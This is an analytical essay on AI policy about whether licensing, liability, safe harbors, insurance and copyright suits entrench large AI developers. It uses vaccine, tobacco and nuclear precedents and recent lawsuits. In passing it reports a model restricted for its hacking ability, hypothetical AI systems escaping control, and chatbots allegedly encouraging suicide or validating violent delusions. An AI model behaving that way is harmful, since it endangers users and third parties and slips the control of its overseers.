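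Pressure to treat firms equally can also extend a policy from one firm to others. Once the government had restricted Anthropic's models because of their hacking ability, it would have had trouble explaining why OpenAI could release a comparable model straight to the public. The timing of the GPT-5.6 request fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that officials thought GPT-5.6 itself was dangerous.

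Precedent can also work through attitudes, because many people, especially those who know little about a subject, assume that a practice must be acceptable if the government already follows it. By July, news reports referred to a "green light" for a commercial software release as though companies had always needed one. This is weak evidence that public opinion had changed, and critics on the left and right were objecting loudly at the time. The assumption would have more influence if the practice continued for several years without a visible scandal.

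Volokh's account of small changes fits this case poorly. He argues that people often ignore a series of minor steps when they would have resisted the whole change at once, but switching off two leading models on a Friday evening was not a minor step. There is also little sign yet of what he calls a political power slippery slope, in which the first decision strengthens the groups that want the second. That could still happen if companies with early access as trusted partners start to lobby for the system that gives them that access.

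Safety advocates shouldn't take too much blame for this. The Commerce Department had its export powers long before anyone proposed an AI license, and the administration that used them had rejected the advocates' proposals. Even if nobody had argued for licensing, the discovery that a commercial model could break into computer systems would probably have led to some emergency measure. The advocates' arguments may have made the actual measure easier to defend.

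Volokh suggests making the feared second step harder, so that people can accept a first step on its merits rather than refuse them all. A firm constitutional right to own guns, for example, should make gun owners less afraid of registration. In AI, a statute could give the government a limited power to stop a release and forbid it to use other powers for that purpose. Conner proposes something similar, a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to a judge and a possible override by Congress. Several bills now before Congress would also set formal rules for blocking models, and courts may add their own limits if they decide that publishing a model's weights is speech.

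A deadline would probably help little unless Congress attaches a consequence to missing it. The FDA had 180 days to answer JUUL's application and took about three years. Automatic approval after the deadline would be reckless for a model that might be dangerous, since the hardest cases take the longest to review. Congress could instead require the agency to explain the delay to a judge and show what it has tested so far and what it still needs to know.

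## Does wider liability weaken large firms or protect them?

Liability lets a company sell first and pay for any harm afterwards, so a newcomer can enter the market without the official approval that licensing requires. People who fear that licensing protects incumbents therefore often prefer liability. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, and the biggest sellers will usually owe the most.

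Large companies, however, cope better with being sued. They can spread the cost of lawyers over many sales, and when lawsuits threaten a whole industry, its leading firms can bargain with the government for protection.

### Who can afford to be sued?

Suppose two companies each have a 1 percent chance every year of causing $500 million in harm. The larger one has $50 billion and can self-insure, or pay claims out of its own money. Its expected cost is $5 million a year, the full expected value of the harm. The smaller one has $50 million and would go bankrupt if it caused the accident. Because it can't lose more than it has, its expected cost is only $500,000 a year. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In this example, liability burdens the larger company more but largely fails to deter the smaller one.

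A legislature could fix that by requiring both companies to carry $500 million in insurance. An insurer that knows little about a new company might charge it $8 million a year, or 16 percent of everything it owns. The larger company could probably satisfy the requirement by showing that it has the money. So a rule that makes small firms take their risks seriously can also drive them out of the market, and it certainly will if no insurer will sell them a policy.

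Rich defendants can also make lawsuits too expensive for plaintiffs to continue. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in a 1988 memo that the company won smokers' lawsuits by making the other side spend all its money, not by spending all of its own. Liability that works this way costs a large company some legal fees but does little for its customers' safety.

### How vaccine makers gained protection from lawsuits

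In the early 1980s, many American parents believed that the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) had caused their children's seizures and brain damage. Many sued before research was done that mostly failed to support the fear of lasting brain damage. Plaintiffs filed nine suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). In 1986 there were 255 suits, and claimants sought more than $3 billion in total (Science-Based Medicine's *Supreme Court Saves Nation's Immunization Program*).

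Liability led two of the three American manufacturers of the DTP vaccine to stop selling it. The third, Lederle, estimated that it might owe 200 times what it earned from a year's sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, doctors ran short of the vaccine. The price of a dose rose from less than a dollar to more than $11 by 1986, but Lederle set most of that aside for lawsuits, so it probably benefited little from its monopoly.

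Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. A family that believes a vaccine has injured a child must first bring a claim against the government in a special federal court. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time, the family doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, and the court usually covers the family's legal fees even if it loses. In return, the act gives manufacturers strong protection. A family can reject the court's decision and sue the manufacturer, but if the vaccine came with proper warnings, the family can't recover damages for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared."

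Parents who considered vaccines dangerous helped write this law. In a statement published by Pharmaceutical Processing World after the 2011 ruling, the National Vaccine Information Center credited its founders with securing the act's safety reporting system and preserving families' right to sue. The group has since become a prominent source of false claims about vaccines, but in 1986 it bargained for things that most safety advocates would want.

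In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can sue over a vaccine's design if the company made the vaccine correctly and gave the required warnings. The case concerned Hannah Bruesewitz, who began having seizures within a day of a DTP shot in 1992. After the special court rejected her claim, her parents sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, for not having developed a safer vaccine. They argued that a side effect was "unavoidable" under the law only if the manufacturer showed that no safer design was available. Six justices disagreed and held that the law treats every side effect that remains after correct manufacture and warnings as unavoidable. Congress had left poor evidence of what it intended. *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption* (2011), from the Congressional Research Service, describes a 1986 committee report that supported the manufacturers' reading and a 1987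 report that left the question to the courts.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling left a "regulatory vacuum", because nobody would now make manufacturers keep their designs up to date (MM&M's *Pfizer vaccine ruling strengthens makers' immunity to lawsuits*). The history of the DTP vaccine is somewhat reassuring. With the 1986 law in force, regulators approved Wyeth's safer version for the last two of a child's five doses in December 1991 and for the first three in December 1996, and Wyeth stopped making the old one in 1998. However, earlier lawsuits may have prompted manufacturers to make the change.

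For injured families, the bargain was mixed but not obviously bad. The fund had awarded about $4.6 billion by 2023. The American Academy of Pediatrics and 21 other health organizations had warned the Court that a ruling against Wyeth might bring back shortages, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Decision in Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* from Pfizer, which by then owned Wyeth. Makers of approved medical devices won similar protection in 2008 without paying for a compensation fund.

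The case that the 1986 law entrenched incumbents is weaker. The law protects a new manufacturer from lawsuits as fully as it protects Merck, and the lawsuits did more than the law to reduce competition. Only four companies supplied the American market in 2011, according to a news report quoted in Respectful Insolence's *The Supreme Court rules on Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), but the number of vaccine makers had been falling since well before the lawsuits.

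### How the tobacco settlement tied states to cigarette sales

In the mid-1990s state attorneys general began suing tobacco companies to recover the cost to their states of treating sick smokers. Four states settled separately, and in November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers, which sold about 97 percent of the country's cigarettes. The companies agreed to stop most outdoor advertising, fund an anti-smoking foundation, and pay the states about $206 billion over 25 years, with further payments after that. The states dropped their claims, but individual smokers could still sue.

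The annual payments depend mainly on how many cigarettes the companies ship. In *The Tobacco Deal* (1998), the economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer analyzed an earlier version of the settlement and pointed out that such payments work like a tax on smokers rather than like damages for past wrongdoing. The companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack within days of the final settlement.

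A manufacturer that had not signed owed nothing, so it could keep its prices low and take customers from those that had. The settlement therefore gave the states a reason to stop it:

1. If the participating companies' combined market share falls more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, and an economic consultant finds that the settlement was a significant cause, they can cut their payments by 3 percent for each additional point.
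2. A state avoids this cut if it has passed a model escrow law and "diligently" enforces it.
3. The escrow law gives each remaining manufacturer a choice. It can join the settlement, or it can deposit money in an escrow account for every cigarette it sells in the state. The deposit in 2003 was about 1.7 cents a cigarette, or 34 cents a pack, before an adjustment for inflation.
4. The money stays in the account for 25 years in case the state ever wins a claim against the manufacturer, which receives the interest in the meantime.

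If a company's investors expect 12 percent a year and the account pays 4 percent, locking up a dollar for 25 years costs the company about 63 cents. A 34-cent deposit therefore costs a company that nobody has accused of anything about 21 cents a pack.

The states had a respectable argument for the deposits. Without them, a new company could sell cheap cigarettes for a few years, pay out the profits to its owners, and have nothing left to pay damages by the time its customers got cancer. But the settlement was also another case of grandfathering, because companies that joined within the first few months got easier terms than later entrants. They pay nothing on sales up to their 1998 market share, or up to 125 percent of their 1997 share if that is larger.

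At first the escrow laws hardly worked, because of a refund rule. Suppose a company sold 10 million packs in 2003, all in a state entitled to 2 percent of the settlement money. It would have deposited about $3.4 million. Had it joined the settlement, it would have paid roughly the same amount, but the state would have received only 2 percent of that, or $67,000. The refund rule let the company take back everything above $67,000. Manufacturers outside the settlement grew from less than 1 percent of the market in 1997 to around 8 percent by 2003. States then repealed the refund rule, and the outsiders' share fell. Some small manufacturers argued in court that the settlement had created an illegal cartel, but federal appeals courts generally upheld the escrow laws.

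The four large companies' combined share still fell to between 85 and 90 percent within a decade. The escrow laws probably slowed the decline.

The settlement looks better as a health measure. The average price of a pack, including tax, rose from a little over $2 in 1998 to around $3 in 2000. About 24 percent of American adults smoked in 1998, 21 percent in 2005, and 11 percent in the early 2020s. Among high school students, the rate fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003. States were also raising tobacco taxes and banning smoking indoors, so the settlement doesn't account for the whole decline, but higher prices do reduce smoking, especially among teenagers. One study attributed about a fifth of the decline in youth smoking from 1999 to 2002 to the foundation's advertising campaign. Even the escrow laws may have helped, by keeping cheap cigarettes from getting cheaper.

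The settlement did more damage to the states' independence. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond before appealing. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states. More than thirty attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, asked the court to lower the bond. The court did, and a higher court later threw out the verdict. Many states have also borrowed against their future payments, so a sudden drop in smoking would hurt their bondholders. The states still raised cigarette taxes, but their reliance on the payments gave them a reason to keep Philip Morris in business.

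### A liability cap that came before the industry

Vaccine and tobacco companies bargained after lawsuits had frightened them, but the nuclear power industry got its protection when it had sold almost no electricity. In the 1950s, American power companies would not build reactors without insurance, and insurers would cover no more than $60 million per plant. A government study in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident might cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September, three months before the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened. The Act required operators to buy the available insurance, promised $500 million in federal money on top of it, and capped total liability at the sum of the two.

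Lawmakers meant the arrangement to last ten years, but Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065. Congress has also improved the arrangement. Since 1975, reactor operators have gradually taken over the government's share, and after a serious accident every operator would have to contribute, so each has a reason to care whether the others are careful. The available total is now about $16 billion, while the Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at roughly $200 billion.

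The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the cap was worth only about $600,000 a year per reactor. Other estimates are many times higher because they are based on a greater probability of an enormous accident, and too few such accidents have happened to show which probability is right. The cap gave the whole nuclear industry an advantage over other ways of making electricity, rather than protecting one nuclear operator from another. It set the industry's liability terms before anyone had a record of how reactors would perform.

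### Making AI developers pay for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the fullest case for using liability to control the risks of advanced AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to three researchers who thought that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, should mostly fill gaps until regulators took over. Weil argues that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that a developer's decisions create risks for other people.

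A person injured by AI in the United States must often prove that the developer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. This is difficult when nobody knows what reasonable care requires, as with a technology its own makers don't fully understand. Weil would instead apply strict liability, so that a developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. The law already does this for unusually dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

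Strict liability alone would not be enough, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was one million or ten million (Noema). Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes that when a system causes a smaller accident that could have gone much worse, courts add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk, so that developers pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens.

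Suppose that releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance of a near miss that costs $10 million. To make the developer face the expected cost of the disaster, the court would have to award

$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

in punitive damages whenever a near miss occurs. If the chance of disaster is one in 10,000, the award becomes $100 billion. A jury would have to choose between these figures, and the experts who testify may disagree about the chance by a factor of a hundred or more.

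American courts couldn't make such awards today. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual harm, which would keep them below $100 million in this example. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law is too restrictive about punitive damages, and his proposal would need a change in doctrine or a very sympathetic court.

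Weil also concedes that a developer that pays heavily for near misses might learn to prevent them without making a catastrophe less likely. For instance, it might block the small frauds that get it sued while ignoring whether a more capable system would escape its control. Everyone else would then lose the warning that near misses provide. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes larger damages when the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. This is sensible in principle, but the jury would also have to estimate how much those precautions would have reduced the large risk, which nobody knows.

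### Would strict liability hurt small developers most?

Critics worry that only the richest developers could survive such a regime. Strict liability alone changes little for a small company with few assets, because a $100 million award would bankrupt it just as a $1 billion award would. Insurance requirements matter much more. Weil's framework, as described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, would make developers carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow. This would keep developers from risking other people's lives without the means to pay damages. But it would also leave a startup with a frontier model facing the same problem as the small company in the first example, which had to find $8 million a year.

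The objection is stronger for open-weight models. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any liability for misuse would in practice be strict liability for their developers. They can't monitor or switch off copies that other people run, so a plaintiff's lawyer could always argue that keeping the weights private would have been more careful.

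Open-weight developers create benefits they can't charge for, such as cheaper products and independent research. A company that pays for all the harm it causes but collects only part of the benefit will publish too little. This complicates the argument that publishing weights should cost developers more if it makes misuse more likely. And as with SB 1047, a rule that discouraged American developers from publishing would leave Chinese open-weight models in use.

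The European Union's new product liability rules are a compromise. For products put on the market after December 9, 2026, they make software companies strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products, including AI, but they exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a business. This exemption protects hobbyists, but it may not protect a company that publishes model weights to attract paying customers.

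Plaintiffs' incentive to sue large developers gives small firms some protection. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. He expects that someone harmed by Manus would sue Anthropic, the easiest target, even if the startup was more to blame. This may be unfair to large developers, as Ball believes, but it would also mean that liability does not mainly crush startups, at least until the large developers rewrite their contracts to make startups reimburse them.

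### Would a safe harbor repeat the vaccine bargain?

Ball would replace much of this liability with certification. A government commission would license private organizations to set safety standards for AI developers. A developer could choose one of these organizations and submit to its audit every year. In return, nobody could bring a tort suit against the developer over harm that users caused by misusing its models. This safe harbor would not cover developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from a developer's own use of its models, such as a model escaping during testing. Companies would still have to obey consumer protection and civil rights laws.

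He mainly argues that AI, like electricity or the telephone, will be part of almost everything people do. We don't make the phone company pay when someone uses a telephone to commit fraud. He also notes that only about half the money in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the vaccine program.

That comparison makes his proposal look better than it is, because the proposal has no compensation fund. If a certified developer's model helped a criminal empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue only the criminal. The table compares the proposal with the earlier bargains.

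| Bargain | What companies gained | What they gave | Where victims' money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | A cap on total liability | Compulsory insurance | Insurers, then the government (now the reactor operators) |
| Vaccine Act, 1986 | No suits over design, few over warnings | A tax on each dose | A federal fund |
| Tobacco settlement, 1998 | An end to the states' suits | Payments per cigarette, limits on marketing | Smokers' own lawsuits |
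| Ball's safe harbor | No tort suits over users' misuse | Certification and yearly audits | The user who caused the harm |

Protecting AI developers now would also be closer in timing to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 than to the vaccine law of 1986. Congress protected vaccine makers after two of three had quit and doctors had run short of vaccine. No leading AI developer has left the American market because of injury suits. Ball would reply that one bad ruling could do great damage during a race with China, so protection should come early. But a legislature that acts early has to guess how much protection developers need, and that guess can stay in law for decades, as the Price-Anderson Act has.

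Certification could entrench the leading firms. It would be voluntary, but business customers might refuse to buy from a supplier that a single lawsuit could ruin, so a startup might have little choice but to get certified. If certification cost a few million dollars a year, it would, like any fixed cost, take a larger share of a small firm's budget than a large one's. Ball wants several competing certifiers partly for this reason, and suggests that some could specialize in startups or open-weight models.

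If certifiers compete, developers may choose the most lenient one. Ball proposes that the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would strip every developer it had certified of protection. He calls this a "blunt instrument", and a government may be unwilling to use it because it might expose half the AI industry to lawsuits in one day. The attorneys general who helped Philip Morris with its appeal bond did so with less at stake.

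Ball mentions a variation that would partly address Weil's concern, in which the safe harbor covers only smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. For larger harms, a developer would have to defend its conduct in court, perhaps with a presumption in its favor. Developers would keep a financial reason to prevent disasters, although a catastrophe could still bankrupt them. A fee on certified developers could pay for a fund like the one for vaccines. With both changes, the proposal would serve the public better than the protection given to vaccine makers, because developers could still be held liable for the worst harms.

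### The chatbot lawsuits

Plaintiffs have begun to test existing law. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases in which families alleged that OpenAI's ChatGPT had reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The cases came from several counties and concern the GPT-4o model (Tech Justice Law Project, *Case Update*). Coordination lets plaintiffs share the cost of evidence and experts, which reduces a large defendant's advantage.

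On June 1 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. By then more than 20 suits against the company were pending, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Courts had refused to let chatbot companies use Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from suits over what their users post. Character.AI, a startup whose chatbots play characters, had settled. Such a settlement compensates a family but leaves no ruling for the next family to use, as Galanter would have predicted.

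Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states share lawyers and their complaints share much of their text, but they filed separately, so with Florida's case, nine state courts will consider similar claims. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they weren't, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Five private suits arrived the same week.

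Other cases concern harm to third parties. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow disputes the company's claim that the First Amendment protects it (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If a court accepted the First Amendment defense, the precedent could protect every developer, including those with much worse safeguards. OpenAI failed to stop a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In November another plaintiff alleged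 that ChatGPT had helped a North Carolina woman plan to murder her husband (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

These cases show that the effect of a safe harbor would depend heavily on its wording. In the best-known suit, over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI has argued that he misused ChatGPT. If a statute protected certified developers from claims over "misuse" without defining the term, those developers would make that argument in nearly every case. Ball's version would not block the states' consumer protection claims, which may be more expensive.

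So far the lawsuits burden OpenAI, the market leader, far more than its rivals. The tobacco settlement suggests that this could change depending on how the states' cases end. If OpenAI agreed to pay the states a share of its future revenue, the states would have a financial interest in ChatGPT's growth and might want laws that make its competitors pay too. A settlement for a fixed sum and specific changes to the product would avoid both problems.

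Legislatures have moved more slowly than plaintiffs. California enacted two relevant laws in 2025. One prevents defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because an AI system acted autonomously. The other lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots that lack required safeguards. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would do nearly the opposite, protecting developers who publish enough information about their models from some suits over professionals' use of AI. Neither bill has become law.

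### What insurers will not cover

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general business policies to exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI. Verisk, which drafts policy language for much of the industry, wrote these optional clauses. W.R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A few specialist insurers sell AI coverage, but their limits are typically tens of millions of dollars, far less than a frontier developer could owe.

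These exclusions favor companies that can self-insure. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims, because insurers wouldn't offer enough coverage. OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million in coverage, although one person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. A startup can't set aside hundreds of millions of dollars, and a hospital or bank may ask who will pay if the startup's product goes wrong.

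Insurers also excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary policies in the 1950s, and American homeowners' policies still exclude them. Nuclear operators solved the problem by insuring one another, and AI developers could do something similar. The nuclear pool charges each large reactor about the same amount, which is reasonable for plants of similar size. Charging every AI developer equally would ruin the small ones, so contributions would have to depend on what each developer's models can do and how widely people use them. Until a pool or a larger insurance market exists, a law requiring every frontier developer to carry full coverage would drive out all but the few that can insure themselves.

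## Would copyright suits against AI developers help the largest of them?

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded. This is the largest known payment by an AI developer to end a lawsuit. Copyright law isn't about safety, but some people who want AI development to slow down have proposed funding similar suits. Developers need enormous amounts of text and images, and courts could make these expensive or unavailable.

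### An alliance with artists

Around 2022, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 was new, the forum post *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed* suggested funding artists' suits against OpenAI, much as the investor Peter Thiel had paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker. A well-funded case would be more likely to set a precedent that developers must license their training data. Models trained on less data would be less capable, which would give safety researchers more time.

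Others later turned this into a broader plan. *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*, a pitch on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, argued that courts can deal with present harms more easily than future risks, and that paying for other groups' suits would improve relations with those groups. Supporters compared such suits to one against a planned coal plant, where neighbors who sue to keep their view can also prevent the carbon emissions that worry environmentalists. Supporters also thought companies would find it harder to weaken a lawsuit than a bill, but they probably underestimated what a company can do in court. A company that expects many similar suits can pay to settle a case before a ruling it fears.

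Critics in these debates pointed out that artists might accept money. Paying royalties doesn't make a model less dangerous, so the alliance could end as soon as the artists got a good offer. Supporters replied that many artists want the right to refuse, which would restrict developers more than a fee would. Critics also worried that a badly chosen suit could fail and set a precedent that helped developers, and that data restrictions might deprive safety researchers of material they needed.

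One commenter on the 2022 post thought that if text became scarce, developers might rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and that this could produce more dangerous systems than training on text. The objection matters less now because developers have since adopted reinforcement learning heavily anyway. Another commenter warned that licensing would favor giant companies that could afford it, and this has become the main argument against the strategy.

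### What the courts have decided

Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original, as Dorrell explains in *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*. No single factor decides the outcome. Copying that serves a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to qualify as fair use than copying that replaces the original.

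In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use. He compared the model to a reader who wants to become a writer, and thought authors had no more reason to complain about competition from it than about schools that teach children to write. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and kept them as a permanent library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use. Under his ruling, a developer that buys its books can train on them without a license.

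Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. He also ruled for the developer, but he expected authors to win many later cases by arguing what he called market dilution. A model can produce an endless stream of competing books, which could reduce sales of human-written ones even if the model never copies a sentence. The authors suing Meta had offered little evidence of this, and Dorrell quotes Chhabria as saying they "made the wrong arguments". In June 2026 the 13 authors asked him for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Their claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other downloaders was still pending in September, as Van der Sar reported in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*.

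*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* set an incumbent against a startup. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each court decision. Ross, founded by three University of Toronto students, built a search engine to answer legal questions in plain language. A contractor for Ross used thousands of headnotes to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several possible answers from court decisions. Ross trained the engine on these memos, but it showed users only passages from the decisions themselves, which anyone may copy.

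In February 2025, a trial judge ruled against Ross over 2,243 headnotes. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, agreed with him on September 29, 2026. In the opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) calls the dispute an ordinary copyright case. Ross had used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw, which it hoped to replace.

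The ruling binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, and judges elsewhere can adopt its reasoning. It is unclear how far the ruling reaches. Like the trial judge, the court stressed that Ross's engine was not generative AI. After the trial ruling, Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found it hard to say why that should matter. Rights holders think the reasoning also applies to generative AI, and Madigan (2026) argues for this view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

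Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed early the next year, saying that the suit had made it impossible to raise money. The lawsuit removed a competitor about four years before any judge ruled on fair use. Meanwhile, Thomson Reuters trained its own AI search tool on the same headnotes.

The most important case is still undecided. The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The US government supports OpenAI, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Until an appeals court rules on generative AI, developers can't be sure whether they need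 licenses.

### What Anthropic bought for $1.5 billion

Although Alsup had approved the training, Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated copies. US law lets owners who registered a work in time claim at least $750 for it, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. For the roughly 482,000 books in the case, total damages could range from about $360 million to about $72 billion.

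The settlement comes to a little over $3,000 a book, about four times the legal minimum. A judge gave it final approval on July 20, 2026, and by then copyright owners had claimed about 91 percent of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train* (2026). She rejected objections that the payments were too small. An author who splits the money evenly with a publisher gets about $1,500 before legal fees. Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, expected publishers and lawyers to take more than 60 percent of the total, which would leave authors less than $1,250 a book on average.

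In return, the owners gave up their past claims over the listed books. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep the models it had trained. It got no license for future training, and authors can still sue if a model reproduces their text. The settlement also ended these authors' chance of getting Alsup's ruling on training overturned on appeal, which was probably worth a good deal to the company.

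Anthropic could afford the copyright settlement it announced. The same week, it announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement was less than 12 percent of the new money and less than 1 percent of the company's value. Stability AI was worth about $1 billion when its image generator, Stable Diffusion, became famous, so a settlement of the same size would have exceeded the value of the whole company.

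A settlement binds only its parties, but the lawyers in the next case can start bargaining at $3,000 a book. That price was for pirated books, though, and under Alsup's ruling a developer can avoid piracy by buying used books and scanning them. Carrier and Slater report that Google spent hundreds of millions of dollars to scan 40 million books, so scanning probably cost it between $5 and $25 a book. The table compares the settlement price with an assumed cost of $20 to buy and scan each book. It includes two collections that AI researchers once used freely: BookCorpus, which came from a site for independent authors, and Books3, which came from pirate sites.

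| Collection | Books | Buying and scanning at $20 each | Settlement price of $3,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 11,038 | $0.2 million | $33 million |
| Books3 | 170,000 | $3.4 million | $510 million |
| Books in the Anthropic settlement | 482,000 | $9.6 million | $1.4 billion |

Many startups could afford to buy and scan these collections, but very few could afford the settlement. If other courts follow Judge Alsup's ruling, the settlement will mainly hurt developers that used pirated books, and a new company can avoid that liability at moderate cost by buying and scanning its books. Carrier and Slater are more worried, because every new developer would have to scan its own copies. At $20 a book, matching Google's 40 million scanned books would cost $800 million.

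If courts decide instead that training requires a license, developers may have to pay prices closer to those in the settlement. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 a book to let an AI company train on their work for three years, and would have received the same amount itself.

### Would required licenses shut out small developers?

A developer that needs permission to train on copyrighted works must first find out whom to ask. Carrier and Slater explain that no complete registry of these works exists. Most books still under copyright are out of print, and an old contract may not show whether the author or the publisher controls the right to train on them. On a site like Reddit, each commenter owns the rights to their comments. Most of the cost of identifying rights holders is fixed, which favors large companies.

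The largest companies also need fewer licenses. Meta and Google can already train on much of what people post on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, because users agreed to this in the terms of service. A startup has no such supply, so if a court required licenses for everything else, it could lose nearly all of its training data, while Meta and Google would lose some of theirs.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation thinks private licensing deals are already helping the largest developers. A developer that fears losing in court may buy licenses even if it believes it doesn't need them. A startup can't afford many deals as large as OpenAI's five-year agreement with News Corp, which the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 could be worth more than $250 million.

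Such deals can also change the law for companies that had no part in them. When judges consider a copy's effect on the market, they may count lost license fees if a working market for licenses exists. In 1994 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against the oil company Texaco for photocopying journal articles, partly because it could have bought a license through the Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses articles for many publishers. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, cites this decision in its brief to Stein and argues that strong markets for AI training licenses now exist. OpenAI helped create those markets, and each license it buys is evidence that other developers could have bought one too. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this kind of argument, because authors can lose license fees only if the law entitles them to charge for training, but Stein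 isn't bound by the two California judges' rulings.

Carrier and Slater doubt that licensing would do much for individual artists. Stable Diffusion was trained on more than 2 billion images. If Stability AI had sold everything it owned and given the artists all $1 billion, they would have received a one-time payment of about 50 cents per image. Companies that own huge collections would do better. Getty says it has 625 million items, and Universal Music owns publishing rights to more than 5 million songs.

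The damage could extend beyond AI companies. Courts have relied on fair use to protect search engines, plagiarism detectors and the scanning of library books for research, all of which require copying entire works to analyze them. EFF fears that a broad ruling against AI training would endanger these uses. A university can't buy millions of licenses to study how language changed, and Carrier and Slater expect copyright owners to neglect research that would bring them little revenue. Authors Alliance complains in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the Ross decision has already done fair use a disservice.

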